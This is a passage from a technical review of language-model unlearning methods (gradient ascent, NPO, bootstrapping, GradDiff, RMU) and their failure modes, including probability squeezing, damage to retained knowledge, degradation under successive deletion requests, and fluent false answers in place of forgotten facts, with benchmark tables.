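Because of that last condition, the probability gains spread differently as unlearning proceeds. The model usually starts out nearly certain of the answer it is meant to forget, so the first steps spread the gains widely, as in the example. The severe concentration comes later, when GA keeps pushing at full strength against an answer whose probability is already close to zero.

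Ren and Sutherland tested the account on direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from which NPO derives, using models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Almost every answer they tracked became less likely during training, including the preferred answers that DPO is meant to reinforce and paraphrases of them. To find where the probability went, they measured the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answers. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. They picked the top tokens afresh at every check, so the rise shows that the model's predictions became more peaked, but not necessarily that any fixed answer gained that much.

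To test this explanation, they also trained the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO. If pushing against unlikely answers causes the trouble, making those answers likely beforehand should reduce it. The top tokens then gained probability more slowly, and the other answers lost less. After four epochs of DPO, this model's responses were preferred to the baseline's in 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

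*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, also attributes squeezing to unregulated training against rejected answers that already have low probability. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, describe the same effect in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In their experiments, further training did not steadily increase the number of problems a model could solve within 128 attempts, which they attribute to probability concentrating on a few solutions. This evidence is less direct than the DPO test, because a loss of variety can have other causes.

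### What happens to the likely answers during unlearning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, looked for the squeezing effect in unlearning on the 10% split of TOFU. Before unlearning, they used beam search to collect a range of the model's answers to the forget-set questions. Beam search builds answers token by token and keeps several of the most probable ones at each step. They sorted the answers by probability into a high band (the top 20%), a middle band (the next 40%) and a low band (the last 40%), then tracked the log-probability of each band during GA or NPO.

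Both methods at first raised the high band's probability as they suppressed the correct answers. The increase lasted under NPO, but under GA the band's probability later collapsed as the updates damaged the whole model.

A language model judge also compared the answers in each band with the original ones. The high band was closest in meaning. Answers given after NPO ranked just below the high band and above the middle band. A retrained model's answers were considerably less similar to the originals than NPO's. The typical NPO answer was therefore close to something the original model would readily have said.

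Beam search finds only fairly probable answers, so even those in the low band are among the more probable things the model could say. The experiment shows probability shifting among these answers but doesn't measure what happens to the huge number of improbable ones.

### Paraphrases and rival facts

Whether this shift leaks the fact or produces a false answer depends on the likely alternatives. Li and colleagues give the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa as an example of a leak. The original answer was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO lowered the probability score for that answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English."

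The worked example helps to explain how this can happen. Where the answer names the language, the alternatives to "English" are rival facts such as "Mandarin", so switching to one of them makes the statement false. At the first word, the alternatives to "Hsiao" include "She", which begins another true sentence. The forget set didn't contain the context "She mainly writes in", so once the model has written those words, unlearning has lowered the probability of "English" only as far as the similarity term carries the change over.

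One GA update can encourage a paraphrase at one position and a false fact at another, because the loss treats every token of the answer alike. A long answer has more positions where the model can switch to a paraphrase, whereas the alternatives to a one-word answer are mostly false facts.

Fine-tuning itself may supply some of those competing answers. Ren and Sutherland found that ordinary training on many question–answer pairs also made a model more likely to answer one question with the answer to another. A model that has learned the details of 200 TOFU authors probably has other authors' professions, birthplaces and awards among its likely alternative answers, and these could gain probability when unlearning suppresses the correct ones.

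### Suppressing the alternatives too

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose suppressing the model's own likely answers along with the forgotten one. They call this bootstrapping and offer two versions.

Bootstrapping-token (BS-T) works at each position of the answer. GA directs its whole push at the correct token. BS-T directs only a share $1-\lambda$ there and spreads the rest over the $k$ tokens that the model currently finds most likely, in proportion to a distribution $q$, which is the model's own prediction rescaled to cover just those tokens. For any alternative $j$, the change in the logit becomes

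$$\Delta z_j=s\,(p_j-\lambda q_j)$$

In the worked example, if $\lambda=0.5$ and the list contains the top two tokens, English and Mandarin, Mandarin's logit rises by 0.14 instead of 0.30. After one step, the probabilities of Mandarin and French have each grown by a little over 50%, so Mandarin no longer grows faster than French.

The update depends heavily on which tokens are on the list. If the list included all four tokens, $q$ would equal the model's full prediction, and the update would be exactly GA with half the step size. Li and colleagues tried lists of 5 to 50 tokens, which often hold nearly all of a confident model's probability. In that case BS-T mostly weakens the GA update without redirecting it, unless a temperature setting flattens $q$ and moves more of the push onto the alternatives. Some of BS-T's benefit could therefore come from smaller updates alone.

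Bootstrapping-sequence (BS-S) works on whole answers. For each forgotten question, it samples one to five answers from the model and adds them to the forget set with a separate weight. A paraphrase such as "She mainly writes in English" can therefore become a target itself. The method can sample once, before unlearning, or repeatedly as the model changes. Repeated sampling can include answers that become likely only after unlearning has suppressed earlier ones. Li and colleagues implemented repeated sampling, but their theoretical analysis covers only a fixed sample.

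With either version, the probability of the high band fell steadily along with that of the forgotten answers. The table shows the combined score on TOFU for Llama 3.1 8B. Every unlearning method also used a retain term. The score is the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score that includes fluency, and higher is better.

| Forget set | GradDiff | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained model |
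|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

BS-S beat NPO on every split, by 0.01 to 0.07. On a model with 1 billion parameters, the margin was 0.03 or 0.04 on every split. BS-T was less consistent and fell below NPO on the 5% split with a 3-billion-parameter model.

On the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge, the main advantage of BS-S over NPO was that it preserved more of the model's other abilities. Both methods brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 58% to 44% with NPO but only to 54% with BS-S. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text, did about as well as BS-S, with 55% on MMLU and 29%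 on biosecurity.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as judge, also rated the answers after bootstrapping as more natural than those of the other methods and less similar to the originals. Neither rating measures truth, so "She writes in Mandarin" would score well on both. The probabilities must still add up to one, so if BS-S lowers the probability of both English and Mandarin, French gains. Bootstrapping is better suited to stopping leaks than to stopping false answers, because a fact has far fewer natural paraphrases than wrong alternatives.

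### Where the account falls short

In the worked example, the most likely alternative ends up with nearly all the probability. Long GA runs on real models can end differently. When Li and colleagues asked a model after GA about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents, it repeated "always" over and over. A larger model gave the same output even for questions about retained authors and world facts. "Always" can hardly have been the runner-up answer to all of these questions, and the answers that had been likely were losing probability by that stage. This probably happens because all positions share the same weights, so a token's small gains at thousands of positions can add up until it overtakes the most likely token at each of them.

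Ren and Sutherland's guarantees also cover only a single update. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, examined whether the effect persists over a whole training run. At each earlier checkpoint, they calculated whether the next update would make the fully trained model's answers to held-out questions more likely. They could assess the part of the loss that suppresses answers separately from the part that reinforces them because gradients add together.

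With NPO alone, on the 5% split of TOFU, the updates pointed towards the final answers at every checkpoint. This fits a steady pull towards particular alternatives. It doesn't establish that the original model had ranked those answers next, since any run that keeps moving in roughly the same direction would give the same result.

The results differed when training also reinforced some answers. In DPO, the part that suppresses answers didn't clearly push towards the final answers on questions from the training dataset. On related questions from another dataset, it pushed away from them early on and towards them only later. In two reinforcement-learning methods, it mostly pushed away from the final answers throughout. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers can't infer the course of such mixed training from the effect of one negative update.

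GradDiff and NPO with a retain term are also mixed in this sense, because they suppress some answers while reinforcing others. But DPO reinforces a preferred answer to the same prompt as the rejected one, so the probability taken from the rejected answer can move to the preferred one. A retain term reinforces answers to other questions, and affects the forgotten question only through the similarity between prompts.

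## Damage to answers outside the forget set

Because prompts resemble each other, training the model to forget one answer also damages its answers to similar questions outside the forget set. Suppose the forget set asks where an invented author was born, and the answer is Santiago. An update can make "Santiago" less likely by weakening the link between the author and the city. It can also do so by making the model less likely to name Santiago in any context, or worse at questions about birthplaces in general. All three changes lower the GA objective, and nothing in the loss favours the first.

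Shared weights matter more because the forget set overlaps with the data to be kept. The two contain many of the same common words, and the remaining data often support the same patterns as the forgotten data, so a model retrained without the forget set would still learn them.

### Common words in the forgotten answers

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* tests how much of the damage comes from lowering the probability of common words along with the facts. On the 5% split of TOFU, NPO reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. GPT-4 marked the words in each answer that carried the unwanted information, and a second run applied NPO to those words alone. Utility still fell by 74%, to about 0.20. The loss on the common words rose even though the objective no longer included them, so updates aimed at the facts must have affected them through the shared weights.

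The proposed remedy adds a preservation loss, which trains the model as usual on the common words in the forgotten answers. The loss needs no retain data because these words come from the forget set. Utility declined much more slowly with this loss at a similar forget quality.

A further change replaces NPO's probability ratio with the token's logit. NPO can make a token less likely by raising its competitors' logits, but the new loss acts directly only on the unwanted token's logit. In the earlier example with English, Mandarin and French, lowering only the logit of "English" would leave Mandarin twice as likely as French, as it was before. In a real model, the competitors' logits can still move because they depend on the same weights. The full method kept most of the utility and reached about the same forget quality as NPO.

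This depends on telling the two kinds of word apart. Besides GPT-4, the paper uses DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words. DistilBERT guesses each word of an answer in turn with that word hidden, and the words it gets right count as common. In "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", it could probably guess "in" and "of" but not "Historical". Even a plain list of function words, such as "the" and "is", helped preserve utility.

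### Patterns that the remaining data support

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, examine what happens when the forget and retain sets are statistically dependent. They begin with a forget set drawn at random from the training data. A retrained model has never seen these examples, so they are equivalent to fresh test data, and its accuracy on them should be close to its test accuracy. With $m$ forgotten examples,

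$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{forget}}|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

If a classifier is retrained without 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance that its accuracy on them differs from its test accuracy by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. A classifier with 90% test accuracy should therefore still get about 90% of the forgotten examples right. Pushing that figure towards zero makes the model less like the retrained one and lowers its test accuracy too.

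In TOFU, a model retrained without the forget set gets the invented facts wrong but still answers fluently. This is a reason for unlearning to preserve the form of the answers but not the facts.

Forget sets are rarely random, so the second part of the analysis uses logistic regression with an exponential loss, which can be solved exactly. In the simplest case, each feature has its own weight $w$, which satisfies $we^{w}=s/\lambda$, where $s$ is the share of examples that contain the feature and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. When GradDiff weights its two terms equally, it replaces $s$ with the retained share minus the forgotten share.

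Take 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples, with a feature that appears in 90 of the first and 5 of the second. With $\lambda=0.01$, the weights are:

| Training | Share used | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original, on all 1,000 examples | 9.5% | 1.71 |
| Retraining on the 900 retained examples | 10% | 1.75 |
| GradDiff | 10% − 5% = 5% | 1.33 |

Deleting the forget set makes the feature slightly more common, so the retrained model gives it slightly more weight, whereas GradDiff gives it much less. Since even the first step goes the wrong way, early stopping can't help, and the original model would match the retrained one better. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the feature is no more common in the forget set than in the retain set. If it is more common in the forget set, GradDiff moves in the right direction but overshoots, taking the weight to zero or below.

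Later training on the retain set may not repair the damage, as a small example shows. A classifier has to separate 14 points at four positions, with 5 negative, 4 positive, 1 negative and 4 positive points in that order. The best boundary misclassifies only the lone negative. If two of the last four positives are then removed, the same boundary is still best, with 11 of 12 points correct. Under GradDiff, however, the two forgotten positives cancel out the two retained ones at the last position. That position then has no effect on training, which settles on a boundary that gets the lone negative right and the two retained positives at the last position wrong. This boundary is a local minimum, so further training on the retained points can stay stuck there.

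The experiments cover image classifiers and compare 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it, even when they added ordinary training on retained images. Some runs seemed to remove ten random images without harm, but only with a learning rate and stopping point that a developer couldn't have chosen without seeing the final score. For one other forget set, which held 0.2% of the data, some runs worked with about 25% of the compute needed for retraining.

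### How far a retained answer moves

Dependence between the sets explains why ascent can go the wrong way, but a developer would also like to know which retained answers will change, and by how much. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive an exact formula for linear regression. They study a form of GradDiff that minimises the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss, so that $\rho=0$ is the same as retraining. With one forgotten example, the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' outputs on a retained question is

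$$\text{gap}=\frac{\rho}{n}\cdot\frac{k_{rf}\,e}{1-a},\qquad a=\frac{\rho}{n}\,k_{ff}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $e$ is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example. The other two quantities describe the geometry of the data:

- The cross-leverage $k_{rf}=x_r^\top H_r^{-1}x_f$ measures how strongly a change aimed at the forgotten input $x_f$ carries over to the retained input $x_r$.
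- The self-leverage $k_{ff}=x_f^\top H_r^{-1}x_f$ measures how distinctive the forgotten input is. It is large when the retained data do little to fix the model's output there.

$H_r$ is the curvature of the retain loss, which is high in directions that many retained examples constrain.

The factor $1/(1-a)$ comes from feedback. With a squared loss, the push against an answer is proportional to its error. The first push increases the error by a fraction $a$, which strengthens the push, which increases the error by a further $a^2$, and so on. The sum $1+a+a^2+\dots$ equals $1/(1-a)$. If a retained answer would move by 0.02 without this feedback, the actual gap is as follows:

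| $a$ | Amplification | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 1 | Unbounded | No solution |

At $a=1$ the ascent term cancels the curvature of the retain loss in some direction. Beyond that point the objective has no minimum, and the weights can grow without limit. Raising $\rho$ also increases the first factor in the formula, so raising it enough to move $a$ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the gap nine times as large, rather than five.

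With several forgotten examples, $k_{ff}$ becomes a matrix, and $a$ is computed from its largest eigenvalue. The factor $1/(1-a)$ is then an upper limit on the amplification. The actual amplification depends on whether the model's errors point in the direction that is amplified most.

For neural networks, the formula is only an approximation near the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a small digit classifier and on the last layer of an image classifier. The predicted and actual gaps on retained examples correlated at 0.72 to 0.97, but relative errors across forgotten and retained examples ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. These tests started from the retrained model and stayed extremely close to it. Real unlearning starts from the original model, and in one demonstration, starting there led to a different solution where the prediction failed. GA without a retain term also ends up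 too far from the retrained model for the approximation to work.

The language-model test used the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the TOFU benchmark. Before unlearning, the researchers scored 400 retained questions by estimated cross-leverage. They then ran GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.49 with the actual gaps, and the average gap in the highest-scoring quarter of questions was 1.3 to 3.7 times that in the lowest-scoring quarter. A developer could use the scores to decide which answers to check first, but they didn't predict how large the gaps would be. Simpler measures, such as the size of each question's gradient, did about as well.

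### Damage measured with a retain loss

The benchmark results below all come from methods that already included a retain term. The first table gives a fuller version of the WMDP comparison by Li and colleagues, who used Zephyr-7B. Guessing also scores 25% on MMLU, so the last column shows how much of the model's MMLU accuracy above 25% each method removed.

| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Above-chance MMLU lost |
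|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64% | 45% | 58% | – |
| GradDiff | 27% | 28% | 43% | 45% |
| NPO | 27% | 30% | 44% | 42% |
| SimNPO | 27% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| WGA | 27% | 30% | 48% | 30% |
| RMU | 29% | 27% | 55% | 9% |

All five methods reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to near guessing, so the differences in MMLU scores don't come from differences in forgetting. Some loss is probably unavoidable, since MMLU includes subjects such as virology and computer security. But GradDiff lost 15 points and NPO lost 14, while a fall to guessing on five of the 57 subjects would lower the average by only about 3.

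On TOFU the damage depends more on the model. The next table gives results for the 10% split. The forgetting score combines four measures of how much of the forget set the model retains, and the utility score again includes fluency. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Forgetting, 1B | Utility, 1B | Forgetting, 8B | Utility, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
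| GradDiff | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| SimNPO | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| WGA | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| RMU | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Retrained model | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

NPO lowered the small model's utility by 0.13 and the large model's by only 0.03. This fits the early finding by Jang and colleagues that unlearning damages larger models less, but the pattern isn't reliable. GradDiff damaged the large model slightly more than the small one, and on the 5% split NPO lowered both models' utility by 0.16. SimNPO preserved nearly all the utility, mainly because it made the models forget so little.

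Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared unlearned models with a retrained one on the 5% split. On retained answers, SimNPO was closest to the retrained model, with a KL divergence of 0.07, compared with 0.78 for NPO and 1.18 for GradDiff. On forgotten answers, NPO was closest at 1.37, compared with 2.29 for SimNPO and 5.32 for GradDiff.

### One deletion request after another

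A company that accepts deletion requests will receive them over months or years, and each round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten out-of-copyright books and then unlearned them one at a time. They tracked the model's scores on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10.

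| Books removed | GA: MMLU | GA: MT-Bench | GradDiff: MMLU | GradDiff: MT-Bench | NPO: MMLU | NPO: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 8.2 | 66% | 8.2 | 66% | 8.2 |
| 1 | 58% | 8.2 | 65% | 8.0 | 66% | 8.2 |
| 5 | 31% | 7.6 | 64% | 4.9 | 62% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 20% | 7.4 | 61% | 4.5 | 55% | 8.0 |

GA destroyed the model's performance on MMLU but left most of its conversational ability, which MT-Bench measures. With GradDiff, the model lost its conversational ability but kept most of its MMLU performance. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have missed one method's failure. On a second model, Mistral-7B, both scores were zero after four books were unlearned with GA. With GradDiff, Mistral-7B's MMLU score stayed at 61% through six books, while its MT-Bench score fell from 7.5 to 2.7.

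There was also little copied text to remove. Before unlearning, Llama's continuations of the first book had a ROUGE-L score of 0.153, hardly more than the 0.138 for books outside the forget set. After GA was used to unlearn that book, the score was 0.143. GA therefore caused large losses on MMLU but only slightly reduced copied text.

Recent papers find similar damage with newer methods. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests four successive unlearning requests on the MUSE news articles. With SimNPO, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the fourth. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) removes successive groups of TOFU authors. When each group held 5% or 10% of the authors, NPO and training on "I don't know" both started with moderately strong scores and then deteriorated significantly.

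Successive unlearning requests can also do more harm than the same requests made separately. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares the two at equal levels of forgetting and calls the extra loss cascading degradation. It attributes this loss to earlier rounds having already partly erased the data in later ones, so that a full-strength round goes too far. GA is especially prone to this because its updates are strongest on tokens that are already improbable.

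Jang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022, when unlearning four batches of 32 passages one after another did far less damage than unlearning one batch of 128. Their passages had little to do with one another, so unlearning the first batches probably did little to make the model forget the later ones. Jang and colleagues also stopped training on each batch once the model had forgotten it.

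Ren and colleagues note that a model often loses well over 3% of its utility per unlearning request. Even at 3%, 20 successive requests would leave it with only 54% of its original utility. They also describe unlearning the whole accumulated forget set afresh each time, which avoids compounding the losses but takes more computation with each request. Handling requests one after another is also a security risk. The threat model in *FIT to Forget* (2026) includes an attacker who submits a large volume of deletion requests to make the model collapse.

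### A search for unexpected side effects

Benchmarks find only the kinds of damage that someone thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended search. A model answers the same groups of related prompts before and after an intervention. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two versions differ. A second language model then uses that hypothesis to guess which version wrote each of a fresh set of answers. The hypothesis counts as validated only if the guesses beat chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

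The unlearned model in the study was a Llama 2 model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich used ordinary fine-tuning on rewritten text, so the results aren't direct evidence about GA. The search validated none of 135 hypotheses on prompts about personality and values, and on average fewer than one of 15 on questions about common misconceptions. It validated about 10 of 50 on prompts where the model had to continue a sentence about a person or a topic.

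In that last group, the unlearned model more often left blanks or repeated the prompt. It also misstated people's roles, gave unsupported figures and invented vague stories in place of concrete information. The effect was mild. Given an answer from each version, the second model could tell them apart about 59% of the time using a typical validated hypothesis and 64% using the best one. Guessing would give 50%. Still, training the model to forget one set of novels had made it slightly less accurate about unrelated people, and the tests of personality and values didn't detect this change.

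### What the remedies cost

A retain loss protects answers that resemble its training examples. In Dou and colleagues' experiment, the retain data for GradDiff were other books, which may be why its conversation score collapsed while its MMLU score held up. A retain loss also doesn't remove the source of the instability. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that GA can make a network's final-layer weights grow without limit, and finds that they still grow excessively under GradDiff. Its remedy passes the added adapter weights through a bounded function so they can't exceed a fixed size.

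Developers can also choose the strength of the ascent term for each forget set. Zhao and colleagues set $\rho$ so that $a$ was about 0.3. Training stayed stable on all 330 forget sets of digits without separate tuning, even though the appropriate $\rho$ varied tenfold between random sets. Their method relies on estimating the curvature more accurately than is feasible for a large language model.

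Gradient projection tries to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. If $g_f$ is the gradient of the forget objective and $g_r$ that of the retain loss, the method removes the part of the first that lies along the second:

$$g_f'=g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

A small enough step along $g_f'$ leaves the retain loss unchanged. How much the projection weakens forgetting depends on the angle between the forget and retain gradients. At 60 degrees the projected step has 87% of the original step's length, but at 10 degrees only 17%, so forgetting is weakened most where the two sets are most entangled.

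An unchanged retain loss doesn't guarantee unchanged answers either. Zhao and colleagues made a classifier forget one digit. Projection, GradDiff and NPO all reduced accuracy on that digit to zero, but projection left a gap of 0.44 on the retained digits, against about 0.03 for the other two methods. In a separate test very close to the retrained model, projected updates left gaps 7 to 15 times smaller than the formula predicts for updates without projection. The experiments don't show why the two results differ.

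The evidence for projection is more favourable when unlearning requests arrive in succession. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports that adding projection to existing unlearning losses retained more utility and improved the balance between utility and forgetting. Two earlier methods designed for successive requests, including the one from *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, failed to maintain both utility and forgetting as requests accumulated.

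Other methods restrict which weights can change. Dou and colleagues fine-tune the model further on the book to be removed, updating only the weights with the largest gradients, and then subtract the resulting change from the model. After unlearning ten books this way, the model scored 60% on MMLU and 8.0 on MT-Bench, better than with NPO on the first and level with it on the second. When they lifted the restriction, the model copied less of the targeted books but lost its general abilities faster.

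RMU has a similar limit. It did well on WMDP, where the hazardous text differs clearly from ordinary text. But on the 1% split of TOFU, with a 3-billion-parameter model, it preserved all the utility and scored only 0.15 for forgetting, compared with 0.54 for a retrained model.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* adds a term that separates the model's internal representations of forgotten and retained text. Over the four requests on news articles, retained knowledge fell by only 3%, compared with 37% for SimNPO alone. But the forgetting score dropped from 0.84 to 0.60, while SimNPO's rose from 0.56 to 1.00, and the two methods finished with similar overall scores. Reducing the new term's weight to 0.3 didn't give a compromise between them, because retained knowledge fell from 0.47 to 0.10 by the third request and 0.06 by the fourth.

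## Fluent false answers in place of forgotten facts

Retain data help keep a model fluent but don't stop it from giving false answers about what it has forgotten. After negative preference optimization (NPO) with a retain loss, a model can answer a question about a forgotten author in a complete, confident sentence that names the wrong city or profession. The model gives this false answer without being trained to, because the forget loss and the retain loss affect different parts of the sentence.

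### How the sentence survives without the fact

Zhang and colleagues suggested that retain data preserve sentence patterns. Many of TOFU's patterns recur from author to author because the authors have the same kinds of attributes, such as a birthplace, a genre and their parents' jobs. Suppose the forget set contains "Her father was a florist" and the retain set contains "Her father was a lawyer" about another author. Both sentences use the template "Her father was a" and differ only in the job that follows.

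The forget loss lowers the probability of every word in the first sentence, and the retain loss raises the probability of every word in the second. The two effects largely cancel on the template, but not in the slot where the job goes, because no retained sentence makes "florist" more likely for this author, while some make other jobs more likely.

The logit updates from the earlier example, which are proportional to $1-p$ for the correct token under both gradient ascent (GA) and ordinary training, give a rough idea of the sizes. Suppose that "was" has a probability of 0.95 in both sentences and that each author's own job has 0.90. "Lawyer" starts at 0.02 for the forgotten author. Suppose also that an update on one author's sentence carries over to the other's at 90% of its strength. One step with equal weights then changes the logits for the forgotten author as follows:

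| Token | Forget loss | Retain loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was" | −0.05 | +0.045 | −0.005 |
| "florist" | −0.10 | about 0 | −0.10 |
| "lawyer" | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.11 |

The logit of "florist" falls 20 times as fast as that of "was", so the model can stop giving the correct job long before its grammar breaks down. The squeezing effect also shifts probability towards whichever wrong job was already most likely.

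The forget and retain losses can still fall out of balance. If the probability of "was" drops to 0.5 in the forgotten author's sentence but stays at 0.95 in the retained one, the forget loss pushes it down by 0.5 and the retain loss pushes it back up by only 0.045. Under GradDiff, the sentence then becomes incoherent. NPO multiplies the forget push by its shrinking weight. At a weight of 0.02, the forget push is only 0.01, which is smaller than the retain push, so "was" recovers.

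Experiments show the same contrast. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reports results for these methods on the 5% split of TOFU, averaged over five runs on Llama models of three sizes. A classifier rated the answers from 0 (gibberish) to 1 (clean).

| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
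| NPO with a retain loss | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| GradDiff | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| GA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

NPO ran for ten epochs and GA for five, so shorter training doesn't explain NPO's cleaner text. The classifier measures only fluency, so a false sentence can score as well as a true one.

GA also leaves much of the information about an author in the model. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a model that had learned ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors, and tried to remove five of them with GA. After 60 steps, the average probability of the targeted answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.31. The average for the other five facts was 0.62, only slightly below the 0.66 for authors outside the request. This is consistent with the model losing the particular answers while still recognising the author and the question.

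An experiment with frozen weights supports the same conclusion. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) insert a learned vector into a model's written reasoning when it is about to state a fact it is meant to forget. They trained the vector to make a refusal likely, and also rewarded it for making text about retained authors likely, up to a limit. Removing the limit made fabricated answers more common, because text about those authors could become more likely than the refusal. With a very weak reward, the model's output collapsed into broken text more often. At the setting they chose, the model refused all 40 questions in the 1% split.

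### The same errors without gradient ascent

Turani and colleagues also found false answers in place of forgotten facts with their own method. It steers the model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged, so the finding is a parallel case and not a test of GA. The method compares each question with the forget set and, if the two are similar, rotates the activations at one layer away from a direction associated with the forgotten text.

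They asked three steered models about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author in the forget set. The table paraphrases the answers.

| Question | Answer in the dataset | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did his parents' jobs influence him? | Father a florist, mother a game developer | Their jobs shaped his outlook | Father a chef, mother a florist | Father a florist, mother a game developer |
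| Did he write any books besides the two named? | Yes, including "River of Jasmine" | No | Yes, "Le Jour de Rêve" | He is known for work in the "Paganism genre" |
| How does he write? | He starts with characters and setting | He keeps his habits private | He uses experience and research | He uses contemplation and experience |

Turani and colleagues explain these answers by treating a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the author, "father's job" and "florist". Steering moves the model away from the object but leaves the subject and relation intact, so the model completes the sentence with something else that fits. The invented book title, for example, is in French, like one of the two titles in the question.

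The substitute answers can also be false in different ways. The 3B model said that the mother, rather than the father, was the florist, which keeps part of the true answer. The 1B model invented nothing about the books but wrongly denied that others exist. The largest model gave the parents' jobs correctly, so the same steering settings failed to suppress that fact.

This explanation rests on sample answers about one author. But gradient ascent and steering work very differently and still lead to similar errors, which suggests that the errors depend on what the model retains as well as on the unlearning method.

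The study also shows answers that kept the expected form but had false details, about authors the model was not asked to forget. After a 1B model was trained with NPO to unlearn ten other authors, it named "The Last Warlock" as another popular book by Evelyn Desmet, while the dataset's answer is "Echoes of Nowhere". With SatImp, a method that reweights the unlearning loss, the answer about Luis Marcelo Garcia's parents was that his father was an electrician and his mother a surgeon, instead of a podiatrist and a tailor.

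### How often unlearned models make things up

Maccoby and Wang counted fabricated answers on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU that adds step-by-step reasoning to the answers. Their main model was an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model based on Llama. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each final answer with the reference answer and gave it one of four labels:

- A leak states all or part of the reference fact, even in different words.
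- A hallucination gives a different fact in its place and contradicts it.
- A collapse is empty, repetitive or meaningless text.
- A refusal gives no answer. This label also covers off-topic replies.

If several labels fitted, the judge chose the first in this list. An answer with one true detail and two invented ones therefore counted as a leak, and a false sentence that ended in repetition counted as a hallucination. A tentative guess, such as "I think he was a lawyer", also counted as a hallucination.

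The reported rates cover only answers that didn't leak. The table converts them into counts, out of 40 questions on the 1% split, 200 on the 5% split and 400 on the 10% split. R²MU adapts representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to reasoning models, and the "I don't know" method trains the model on example answers that admit ignorance.

| Method | Split | Leaked | Fabricated | Refused | Collapsed | Fabricated share of non-leaking answers |
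|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1% | 25 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 53% |
| GA | 5% | 151 | 46 | 0 | 3 | 94% |
| GA | 10% | 324 | 72 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| GradDiff | 1% | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| GradDiff | 5% | 156 | 42 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| GradDiff | 10% | 359 | 39 | 0 | 2 | 95% |
| GA with KL | 1% | 32 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 88% |
| GA with KL | 5% | 175 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 96% |
| GA with KL | 10% | 308 | 85 | 3 | 4 | 92% |
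| "I don't know" | 1% | 13 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 19% |
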